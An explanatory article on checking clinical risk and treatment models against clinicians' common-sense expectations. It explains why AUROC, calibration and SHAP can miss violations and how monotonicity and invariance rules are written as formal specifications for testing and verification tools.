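# Checking clinical decision support models against common-sense expectations

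## What is a behavioural expectation, and why do accuracy scores miss violations?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis, an alert or a treatment suggestion for a particular patient. It can be as simple as an electronic version of a printed table or as complex as a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of hospital records. Clinicians have expectations about how either kind should behave before they see any output. For example, predicted risk should not fall when a disease is more advanced, and advice should not change because a colleague worded the same findings differently.

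A behavioural expectation is a view that clinicians hold, before seeing a model, about how its output should or should not change, or what range it must fall within. A violation is a case in which the model breaks that expectation. Developers seldom report violations. They mostly report a model's accuracy across a population of patients, and a model can score well on accuracy while breaking expectations that any junior doctor would take for granted.

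### Four kinds of decision support

Rule sets and scores are the simplest kind of clinical decision support. People write them down in advance, and anyone can read them line by line. For example, the risk tables of the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) estimate how likely a bladder tumour is to come back. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used these tables as the benchmark for a newer model. One common-sense expectation is that a patient with four tumours should not get a lower risk than the same patient would with one.

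Learned risk models do a similar job, except that an algorithm works out the link between inputs and outcomes from the records of past patients. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 US patients with prostate cancer to train models that predict, from 23 inputs, who would be alive ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect that a later cancer stage, with everything else the same, will not raise predicted survival, but in some cases it did.

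A treatment adviser suggests an action, or often a series of actions over months or years, instead of estimating a risk. *Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a system for recurring bladder tumours. In reinforcement learning, software learns a course of action from the rewards that follow its earlier choices. One expectation of any treatment adviser is that it never suggests a drug to which the patient has had a severe allergic reaction, however good the predicted result.

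Language models take free text as input and produce text as output. A clinician might paste in an admission note and ask for the likely diagnosis or the next test to order. The model should give the same advice if the note states the same facts in different words or has a typing error.

### AUROC compares patients with each other

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the outcome.

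AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how often a model predicts a higher risk for a patient with the outcome than for a patient without it, across all possible pairs of such patients. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave no woman with a risk high enough to justify advanced surgery, but it would not change the AUROC.

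Patients with rare conditions also have little effect on AUROC. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, AUROC is calculated from 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, each with one patient who has the outcome and one who doesn't. Suppose five of the 1,000 have a rare condition, and two of those five have the outcome. Those two are in 2 × 900 = 1,800 pairs and the other three are in 3 × 100 = 300, with six pairs counted twice. The five patients are therefore in 1,800 + 300 − 6 = 2,094 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. Even if the model misranked all five in every one of these pairs, AUROC would change by at most 0.023.

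Even that figure requires an unlikely ranking, with the two patients who have the outcome at the bottom and the three without it at the top. A model that had learned to treat the rare condition as protective would put all five near the bottom. That would be correct for the three who stay well, and the model would lose at most 1,800 pairs, or 0.020. When researchers validated ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. A model could therefore be wrong about every patient with the rare condition and lose only about as much as the margin of error.

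Net benefit, the usual measure of clinical utility, also barely changes in this example. It is the share of patients whom the model rightly flags, minus a weighted share whom it wrongly flags. At a decision threshold of 10%, a wrong flag counts one ninth as much as a right one. If the model moves all five patients from above the threshold to below it, net benefit falls by (2 − 3/9)/1,000, which is less than 0.002.

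AUROC can also miss violations that affect most patients, because it compares people who differ in age, history, blood results and much else. An expectation about cancer stage concerns how one person's prediction should change when only the stage changes. A test set of real patients contains almost no pairs that differ only in stage, so the ranking can stay intact if the other inputs carry enough information to sort people. This is how a bladder cancer model came to predict better outcomes for more advanced disease with no visible drop in AUROC.

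### Calibration averages over groups

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of it, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of the outcome. ADNEX did not meet this requirement in the validation study, where 23% more tumours were malignant than predicted. Weak calibration also requires that predictions not be, on average, too extreme or too close to the overall rate. Moderate calibration, which a calibration plot displays, requires that 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, and the same must hold at every other predicted risk. Strong calibration requires agreement for every combination of input values.

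A calibration plot can look perfect for a group that contains large errors. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 200 patients, and 20 of them have the outcome. The group's point falls exactly on the diagonal. But ten of the patients might have a rare condition with a real rate of 40%. About four of those ten would have the outcome, leaving 16 outcomes among the other 190 patients, a rate of 8.4%. The 10% prediction is far too low for the ten and slightly too high for the other 190, but these errors cancel in the group average.

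Strong calibration would rule this out, but Van Calster and colleagues call it practically unachievable. Even if each of the 23 inputs in the prostate cancer study had only two possible values, there would be more than eight million combinations, far more than the study's 85,432 patients. Separate calibration plots for chosen subgroups are a workable compromise, but someone has to identify the right subgroups first. A strongly calibrated model still only matches the records, so if the records contradict medical knowledge, as they did for a pneumonia model in which asthma looked protective, the model will too.

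### SHAP and partial dependence plots describe the model

AUROC and calibration compare predictions with outcomes. Developers often add a figure showing how the model uses its inputs, as evidence that it is not a black box.

The commonest such picture comes from SHAP, a method that splits one prediction into a contribution from each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined the contributions so that they add up:

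prediction for this patient = average prediction + sum of the contributions

The calculation starts with the average prediction, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the patient. It then adds the patient's input values one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. When inputs interact, the order matters, so each input's final contribution is its average change over all possible orders.

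A contribution therefore measures how far a patient's value moves the prediction from the average. A clinician's expectation is about how the prediction changes when the value goes up one step from its current level, which can be quite different. For example, a model might have stage as its only input, with patients spread evenly over four stages and an average prediction of 20%. Because there is only one input, its SHAP contribution is the prediction minus that average.

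| Stage | Predicted risk | SHAP contribution of stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −15 points |
| 2 | 20% | 0 points |
| 3 | 30% | +10 points |
| 4 | 25% | +5 points |

For a patient at stage 3, the stage contributes +10 points to predicted risk, but moving to stage 4 would lower the prediction by five points. The positive contribution therefore doesn't mean that a higher stage raises predicted risk. At stage 2 the contribution is zero, although a change of stage in either direction would shift the prediction.

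Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods like SHAP whose contributions add up in this way, and model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For these, someone who sees only the contributions cannot, in general, do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. This is a worst-case result. It does not apply to linear models or mean that SHAP usually gets the direction wrong, though they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest instead changing the input, running the model again and checking how the output changes.

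Summary charts lose even more information. A bar chart of SHAP importance ranks inputs by the average size of their contributions, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative. In the bladder cancer model, Abbas and colleagues found that the individual SHAP values showed the reversal but the importance chart did not.

Partial dependence plots come closer to what a clinician wants to know, because they show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. To make one, Vallon and colleagues set the input to its lowest value for every patient in the test set, run the model on all of them and take the mean prediction. They repeat this for each higher value and join up the means. Using this method, they found that predicted survival went up and down erratically across tumour stages in a model with an AUROC of 0.77.

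If the average prediction moves the wrong way between two values, the prediction must have moved the wrong way for at least some patients. But the average can also move the right way while some patients' predictions move the wrong way. Suppose that a higher stage raises predicted risk by two points for 95 patients and lowers it by ten points for five. The average still rises by 1.4 points, so the plot shows no violation. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example, using simulated data. The outcome rose steeply with one input for about half of the 1,000 cases and fell just as steeply for the rest, depending on the value of another input. A model trained on these data had a nearly flat partial dependence plot, as if the input had no effect. Plotting a separate curve for each case showed the two opposite slopes.

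### Nobody knows the right risk for one patient

Checking each of a model's risk predictions against a correct answer is difficult. This is an example of what Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the "test oracle problem", the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong. A tester can look up the right output of a payroll program, but a clinician who reads that a patient has a 30% risk of dying has no correct figure to look up. Whether the patient lives or dies does not show if the prediction was right, since a 30% risk is compatible with both.

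There may be no correct figure for a patient's risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue that a truly individual risk does not exist. A predicted risk is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same input values, and every patient belongs to countless such groups. Choosing different inputs changes the group and therefore the risk. The researchers trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the modelling method, how the inputs were measured, which hospital supplied the data and the random sample of patients. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93. Yet with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of each woman's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and one woman's spanned 99.

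People often do know how two risks should compare. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, showed how to use this kind of knowledge to test programs without an oracle (a way to check whether an output is correct). The tester runs the program on related inputs and compares the outputs. Wu, E and Chen (2026) apply the idea to intensive care in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*. No one knows the risk of death for a given patient whose blood lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, is moderately raised. But if lactate rises into the range of septic shock and nothing else changes, the predicted risk should not go down. Much medical knowledge is comparative in this way, so it can be used to test a model even though it doesn't give the correct risk.

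### Equally accurate models can behave differently

High accuracy does not guarantee sensible behaviour, because models that behave differently can score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. The model the developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training.

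Their clinical example is a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three variants of the network. On a measure of accuracy related to AUROC, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day in the test data, and in a second test also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these data, so a model that had learned physiology should barely have reacted, though the researchers concede that kidney function varies somewhat over the day and that the extra blood tests carry some real information. Performance dropped, and the 15 scores spread apart. Two versions that differed only in their random seed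 reacted very differently to the same change, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or moments from those that flipped in the other.

They saw the same pattern in language. They produced 100 models from five copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. It varied far more on most of the harder tests, which included sentences with spelling errors or empty added phrases, and the standard score was a poor guide to which models would do well on them. BERT is an early model and very small by today's standards, so the specific figures are weak evidence about current systems.

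D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data lead every model to the same mistake. In those cases, a better-behaved model may fit the data less well, whereas under underspecification a well-behaved model with the same accuracy may be available. In a preliminary check on the kidney data, a version trained without the time stamps predicted as well as the others. But a developer can choose the better-behaved of two equally accurate models only if somebody has measured how they behave.

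## How is an expectation written so that a computer can check it?

A specification is an expectation written precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a model meets it. Any intensive care doctor would understand "A higher lactate should not lower the predicted risk of death", but a programmer testing it would have to decide how much higher the lactate should be, which patients to include, and whether a fall of a tenth of a percentage point counts. Two programmers who made different choices could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

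### From a sentence to a formula

If f is the model and x is a patient's record, then f(x) is the predicted risk of death. The test compares f(x) with f(x′), where the altered record x′ is a copy of x with one stated change. Here the change is a rise in lactate, and the tester must choose its size. Wu and colleagues used fixed steps that clinicians would regard as meaningful, such as five years of age or 15 mmHg of blood pressure. Abbas and colleagues moved each input to the next-worse value found among their patients, which suits an input with only a few levels, such as tumour stage.

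A large step can miss a dip. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 10%, 20%, 15%, 22% and 30% at lactates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mmol/L. Steps of 2 mmol/L show only rises (10 to 15, 20 to 22, 15 to 30), but the step from 2 to 3 mmol/L shows a fall of five percentage points.

The plausible domain is the set of records, real or altered, to which the specification applies. Without one, a tester could raise lactate to 500 mmol/L and blame the model for an odd answer. In a pilot study of heart disease models, Wu and colleagues limited age to 18–100 years and resting blood pressure to 80–220 mmHg, and dropped any altered record outside those limits. Such limits are easy to write, but they allow many combinations of values that no patient has. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the inputs a network will encounter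 in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a set of small regions, each around a record in the training data.

Testers should also report how many cases remain inside the domain. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and retrained their models on the faulty data. Adding 15 mmHg then gave −115, which is below the lower limit, so the filter removed all 61 test patients. The violation rate, the share of tested cases that are violations, appeared as 0% because no cases remained to be tested.

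The tolerance, ε, is the largest wrong-way change in predicted risk that the tester will ignore. Wu and colleagues chose 0.01, or one percentage point, for input changes that should move the risk in a known direction, and 0.05 for input changes that should make no difference. A fixed tolerance works badly at low risks. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.8%, it cannot fall by more than one point, so the test can never flag a wrong fall for this patient. Small falls can also add up. A prediction that drops by 0.9 points at each of five steps passes every single-step test but ends 4.5 points lower. Comparing the first record with the last would catch this.

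Allowing a tolerance is safer on the model's output than on the limits of the input domain. The organisers of an annual contest for neural network verification programs found this when checking counterexamples, which are records or pairs of records on which a model breaks the specification. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one program could therefore prove a specification while another refuted it with an input the specification did not cover, and the judges could count both as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The output may fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, to allow for rounding, but such a near miss cannot overturn another program's proof.

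With these choices made, the sentence about lactate becomes:

For every x in D such that x′ is also in D: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01

Here D might be the records of adults in intensive care with a lactate between 0.5 and 20 mmol/L, and x′ is x with lactate 1 mmol/L higher.

### Every patient, most patients or the average

The words "for every" are the formula's quantifier, and they are as much a choice as the tolerance is. The same expectation has at least three versions:

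- **Every patient:** f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε for all x in D.
- **Most patients:** f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε for at least, say, 95% of the x in D.
- **The average:** the mean of f(x′) − f(x) over D is at least zero.

The average version can hide violations, just as a partial dependence plot can. If the rise in lactate adds 6 points of risk for 80% of patients and subtracts 10 for the other 20%, the average change is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 points. The model meets the average version, but it violates the expectation for one patient in five and fails the other two versions.

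The "most patients" version depends on who the patients are. The liver clears much of the body's lactate, and a model might go wrong mainly in people with liver disease. The same model, checked with the same formula, could then have a violation rate of 4% in a general intensive care unit and 40% in a liver unit. The "every patient" version doesn't depend on the mix of patients, and a single counterexample refutes it. But it is the hardest version to establish, because D contains far more possible records than any hospital has patients.

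### Seven types of specification

Most expectations of a decision support model fit one of seven patterns.

| Type | Formula | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε, where x′ is x with one input raised | A higher lactate does not lower the predicted risk of death |
| Invariance | −ε ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ ε, where x′ is x with a change that should not matter | Moving a patient to a different type of intensive care unit does not change the predicted risk |
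| Output bound | f(x) ≤ B for every x in D | A suggested dose is never above the maximum |
| Required answer | f(x) = a for every x in a list of clear-cut cases | A potassium of 7.5 mmol/L always sets off an alert |
| Limit on jumps | −L × d ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ L × d, where x′ is x with one input changed by d | A lactate of 4.1 instead of 3.9 mmol/L does not add 20 points to the risk |
| Agreement between outputs | f₃₀(x) ≤ f₉₀(x) | Predicted 30-day mortality never exceeds predicted 90-day mortality |
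| Rule over time | c(t) ≤ C for every time t | The amount of a drug in the blood never passes the safe limit |

Expectations about output bounds, required answers and agreement between outputs concern one record at a time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the general form, in which the output must satisfy a postcondition whenever the input satisfies a precondition. Expectations about monotonicity, invariance and limits on jumps compare two records. Computer scientists call a property that compares several inputs a hyperproperty, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) formalises monotonicity as one.

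**Monotonicity** is the property that raising one input, with the others fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call this weak monotonicity. In their strong version the other inputs may differ too, so a patient whose lactate is at least as high as another's must have at least as high a predicted risk. No useful risk model could meet this, because any two patients with the same lactate would need the same predicted risk, regardless of age, diagnosis or any other input.

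For some inputs, both high and low values are dangerous. For sepsis, Wu and colleagues treat a temperature above 38.3 °C and one below 36 °C as equally valid reasons for risk not to fall. A tester can write this as two specifications, one for a rise from a normal temperature and one for a drop.

**Invariance** means that a change to the input that should not matter leaves the output the same, within the tolerance. A small change in risk can still change a decision. If a predicted risk goes from 8% to 12%, the model passes with a tolerance of 0.05, but the new risk triggers an alert set at 10%. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a formula that suits models whose output is a choice. It requires the model's top-ranked answer to be identical whenever two records agree on the inputs that matter.

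**Limits on jumps** resemble robustness as Cordeiro and colleagues define it, which requires that all records within a small distance of a given one produce nearly the same output. Such a limit can be wrong for simple tools. A printed score that adds a point at age 65 jumps on the patient's 65th birthday, and its designers accepted that so doctors could add up the score at the bedside.

**Agreement between outputs** matters most when a hospital uses separately trained models, because separate training does not ensure that a 30-day model's predictions stay below those of a 90-day model.

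**Rules over time** are the hardest to check directly, because treatment has no fixed length. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) considers vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. The paper reduces the rule that the drug's concentration must never pass a safe limit to a rule about a single dose. If the current concentration is within the limit, then that concentration plus the peak rise from the next dose must also be within it. The paper proves separately that a system which obeys this rule at every dose keeps the concentration within the limit throughout treatment.

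A model can meet many of these specifications and still be useless. For example, a model that gave every patient a 20% risk at both 30 and 90 days would satisfy monotonicity, invariance, the limit on jumps and agreement between outputs. But it would fail a list of required answers that included both high-risk and low-risk cases, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Developers therefore need both behavioural specifications and accuracy scores.

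### The three test types of CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known attempt to organise such tests. It was developed for language software, and it prompts testers to try three kinds of test on each ability a model should have.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, which corresponds to required answers in the table above. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. It is the text version of a monotonicity test, with the tester adding a phrase instead of raising a number.

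Ribeiro and colleagues added sentences such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked that the models did not rate the tweets as more positive. They set a tolerance of 0.1, counting a failure only if the score rose by more than that. One commercial product failed 34.6% of these tests, while four other models failed between 0% and 13.2%. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so these rates are weak evidence about current language models, but the same test design can still be used to test them.

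Invariance and directional tests derive from metamorphic testing and, like it, don't require known right answers. Ribeiro and colleagues also used these two types of test for some checks of whether a model's answers agree with each other. For example, if question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A, but two models that detect duplicate questions broke this rule in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases. CheckList's tests run on finite lists of separate examples, so it has no obvious way to express a bound that must hold over a whole domain, or a rule over time.

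Having the types written down seems to help people think of tests. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

### "All else equal" can describe an impossible patient

Weak monotonicity assumes that one input changes while every other input stays fixed. Some inputs can't stay fixed, because hospital software calculates them from the one that changes. Mean arterial pressure, for example, is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. The SOFA score, which grades organ failure, is the sum of scores for six organ systems, one of which depends on mean arterial pressure. In the catalogue of intensive care tests by Wu and colleagues, one test changes only the SOFA score and another changes only mean arterial pressure. If a model takes both as inputs, lowering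 the pressure from 80 to 60 mmHg should usually also raise the SOFA score by at least a point.

A check can report a false violation if it changes one input but not the others that depend on it. Suppose we expect that a drop in blood pressure does not lower the risk of death for a patient in septic shock. A model takes systolic, diastolic and mean pressure as inputs, and its predicted risk rises by 0.5 points for every mmHg that the mean falls and drops by 0.1 points for every mmHg that the systolic pressure falls. If the check lowers only the systolic pressure, the predicted risk drops and the model appears to violate the expectation. But when systolic pressure falls by 1 mmHg and diastolic pressure stays the same, the mean also falls by about a third of a mmHg. With both changes included, the predicted risk rises by about 0.07 points, as expected.

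| Record | Systolic | Diastolic | Mean | Change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 60 | 80 | |
| Systolic lowered, mean left alone | 90 | 60 | 80 | −3 points |
| Systolic lowered, mean recalculated | 90 | 60 | 70 | +2 points |

The model appears to break the expectation only because the tester left the mean at 80, which nobody with a blood pressure of 90/60 has. Once the tester recalculates the mean, the risk rises as it should. If the model did not take diastolic pressure as an input, a systolic pressure of 90 with a mean of 80 would be possible, because a patient at 90/75 has those values. The test would then concern the gap between the two pressures, which is a different clinical question.

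When two inputs are linked, passing a test that changes one at a time is more reliable evidence than failing it. If the risk never falls when either input worsens alone, it cannot fall when both worsen, because the joint change is one single change followed by the other. This holds only if the plausible domain includes the record with just one input changed. If each test tolerates a small fall in risk, the joint change could lower the risk by as much as the two tolerances combined.

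Database designers have names for such links. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, describe three kinds:

- A functional dependency means that some inputs fully determine another, as height and weight determine body mass index.
- A domain constraint limits one input's values according to another's.
- A denial constraint forbids a combination outright, such as two mutually exclusive categories.

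Lee and colleagues studied SHAP, which also scores made-up records. In their loan applicant example, it combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". Their software finds exact dependencies in a data table, and a tester could use the same technique to list linked inputs before altering any. Making the list would still require medical knowledge. *Patient-Zero* (2025), which generates artificial patient records, includes rules that a description of anaemia must agree with the haemoglobin result and that some diagnoses require the patient to have ovaries.

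Abbas and colleagues removed composite inputs that repeated information about tumour stage or carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease. One overlap seems to have remained, because their worst stage, Tis, is the code for carcinoma in situ, which was also a separate yes-or-no input. Changing only the stage from T1 to Tis for a patient without carcinoma in situ therefore creates a contradictory record. This cannot account for their main finding, because predicted risk fell in 74.3% of the stage tests, and at most 183 of the 387 patients who could move up a stage (47%) started at T1.

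Many inputs are related, but not by an exact formula. A high lactate usually goes with more acidic blood, but no equation gives one patient's acidity from the lactate alone. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that when inputs depend on each other, altering one of them can push a model into regions where it had no training data, and its output there may mean little. A tester can keep only altered records that resemble real ones, or change several inputs together. For the second option, Sharma and Wehrheim define group monotonicity, in which several inputs may worsen while the rest stay fixed. Wu and colleagues use a sepsis test of this kind, raising heart rate and lowering systolic pressure at once. When such a test fails, however, it doesn't show which input caused the failure.

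Unit errors also produce false violations. A lactate of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. Suppose the model takes lactate in mg/dL, but the tester is thinking in mmol/L and replaces 18 with 5 to simulate septic shock. The altered record now describes a healthier patient, so the model correctly lowers its risk estimate and the tester records a violation. The mistake can also be in the model's data. Wu and colleagues list a mix of Fahrenheit and Celsius among the faults their tests could reveal. In either case, a clinician who reads the altered record with its units is likely to spot the problem quickly.

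### Three notations for the same expectation

The formula for lactate is compact, and a clinician can learn to read it in a few minutes, but no software runs it as it stands. One way to make it executable is to write a query for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. VNN-LIB is the standard query language for neural networks. In its second version, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out, the core of the query for a model with two inputs would look roughly like this:

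```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f_copy (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))          ; lactate is the same or higher
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))          ; age is the same
(assert (< W[0] (- Y[0] 0.01)))  ; risk is over a point lower
```

The query describes a violation of the expectation. A solver can only determine whether some input satisfies the constraints, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, the person writing the query has to negate any claim about every patient by hand. A result of "satisfiable" means that the solver has found a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that no pair of records within the stated limits violates the expectation.

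Sharma and Wehrheim give a complete example using a small decision tree for granting loans. They checked whether a longer employment contract could ever lead to a smaller loan. The solver returned two applicants with the same income, one with a contract length of 9 and a high loan, the other with a contract length of 10 and a medium loan.

The query above declares the network twice because monotonicity compares two records. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one input to one network, so users had to merge two copies of a model into a single file. Roy and colleagues name monotonicity as a use for the new "equal-to" line. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest already came with a version in the new format. However, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) reports that the second copy doubled the size of the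 problem for a tree-based model of earthquake damage.

A specification language sits between the formula and the query. In Vehicle, the example that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, developed, the same rule might read:

```
@property
lactateRule : Bool
lactateRule = forall x y .
  plausible x and plausible y and
  onlyLactateDiffers x y and x ! lactate <= y ! lactate =>
    (risk y) ! 0 >= (risk x) ! 0 - 0.01
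```

The terms "plausible", "onlyLactateDiffers" and "risk" are defined elsewhere in the file, and the software negates the expectation. Developers usually rescale inputs before training. If the mean lactate is 2 mmol/L and the standard deviation is 1.6, a value of 4 mmol/L becomes 1.25, and a solver query has to use 1.25. A Vehicle file states this conversion once and uses mmol/L everywhere else, and the software converts the values. Daggitt and colleagues argue that experts who know nothing about machine learning can then read and check a specification.

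Sirman and colleagues' vancomycin specification, written in Vehicle, covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white cell count of 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. A clinician would see straight away that this leaves out a woman who weighs 45 kg and anyone with a low white cell count after chemotherapy, so a guarantee based on the specification does not cover them.

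Translating a specification into a solver's language can also change its meaning. Sirman and colleagues originally required that a dose never be negative (0 ≤ dose). Their solver could not handle the strict "<" in the negation, dose < 0, so they changed the rule to 0 < dose, whose negation the solver accepts. Taken literally, the new rule requires every patient to receive some vancomycin, including those who need none, so they treat any dose below a very small amount as zero.

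### Expectations that resist formalising

"The advice should be reasonable" is not a specification in any notation, because it specifies no input to change and no range for the output. Deciding whether advice is reasonable also requires the same judgement that the clinician wanted help with. Parts of the expectation can still be made specific. A doctor asked for examples of unreasonable advice might mention giving a drug to which the patient is allergic, exceeding the maximum dose, or sending home a patient in shock. A computer can check for each of these, but no such list is complete, so people have to review the rest.

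Other expectations cannot be written as checkable rules because nobody can define exactly which inputs they apply to. Doctors agree that a normal chest X-ray should not lead to a diagnosis of pneumonia, but no formula can identify a normal X-ray from its pixels. Testers have to use images that radiologists have labelled as normal, so they can check the model's answers on only a few thousand X-rays instead of all normal ones.

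When a model replies in free text, a tester who expects "the same advice" has to define what counts as the same, because two replies can recommend the same blood test without sharing a sentence. Comparing only the recommended test is simple, but it would miss a reply that left out an important warning.

Open-ended exceptions are also hard to write for a computer. Clinicians often have expectations like "this should raise the risk, unless there is some good reason why not". A computer can check this only if it has a complete list of the good reasons. Requiring the expectation to hold for most patients instead of every patient avoids the list, but then nobody can tell whether a particular violation is a fault in the model or one of the exceptions.

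## Where do expectations come from, and what if the data contradict them?

Developers can take expectations from guidelines, published risk scores, physiology, surveys of clinicians, or ethical and legal norms. Whatever the source, the data will contradict some expectations. The developer then has to work out whether the problem is the expectation, the records, or how a hospital plans to use the model.

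### Four sources and what they cost

Guidelines and published risk scores are the easiest source of expectations, because a committee has already debated them. The EORTC tables, for example, give more points for more tumours, and a tester can copy that direction into a specification. Published cut-offs are less trustworthy than published directions of effect. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* warns that an "optimal" cut-off often marks little more than the middle of the group studied. A specification that requires risk to jump at exactly that value could fail a good model.

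Physiology, the source of the lactate rule, covers inputs that no guideline mentions, and using it takes little beyond a specialist's time. But it describes what a disease does to the body without accounting for the treatment that patients in hospital records received, which causes many of the clashes between expectations and data.

Surveys take more time and money, but they show whether colleagues share an expectation. For *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues paid 15 clinicians $100 each to judge the risk of 126 groups of patients. The task took 41 minutes on average, so the survey required about ten hours of clinicians' time and $1,500 in payments. For *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), Digitale, Franzon and colleagues asked 25 staff in children's intensive care about 46 groups, and the median time was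 20 minutes. Vallon and colleagues also surveyed clinicians for their prostate cancer model.

Ethical and legal norms differ from other expectations because data cannot refute them. If a hospital decides that insurance should not affect how urgently it treats patients, that decision still holds even if insurance predicts who dies. A norm is easy to write down, but people may take years to agree on it, and making a model comply with it may reduce the model's accuracy. A US federal rule issued in 2024 required hospitals that receive federal money to identify decision support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce any resulting discrimination.

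Clinicians often disagree, and an average can hide this. Gennatas and colleagues had clinicians rate each patient group's risk from 1 (much lower than for patients overall) to 5 (much higher). If half the panel answers 1 and half answers 5, the mean is 3, which is also the rating for "no effect". They therefore calculated the standard deviation of the answers for each group. When they compared the clinicians' ranking of the groups with the ranking in the data, they divided each difference in rank by this standard deviation, so that a difference counted for less when the panel was split. A difference of 40 places scores 80 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 40 if it is 1.

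Digitale and colleagues used the same method and found that answers varied with the clinicians' role and experience, but this made little difference to the result. When they kept only the answers of the 12 attending physicians, who make the final decision, eight of the 11 most disputed groups stayed the same. They also point out that if all the experts share a bias, their agreement gives that bias more weight.

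A pass-or-fail test needs a simpler approach. The tester can write specifications only for expectations that nearly everyone on the panel shares, and leave the rest for discussion.

### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known case of data contradicting an expectation comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals. The outcome was death in hospital, though some later papers misreport it.

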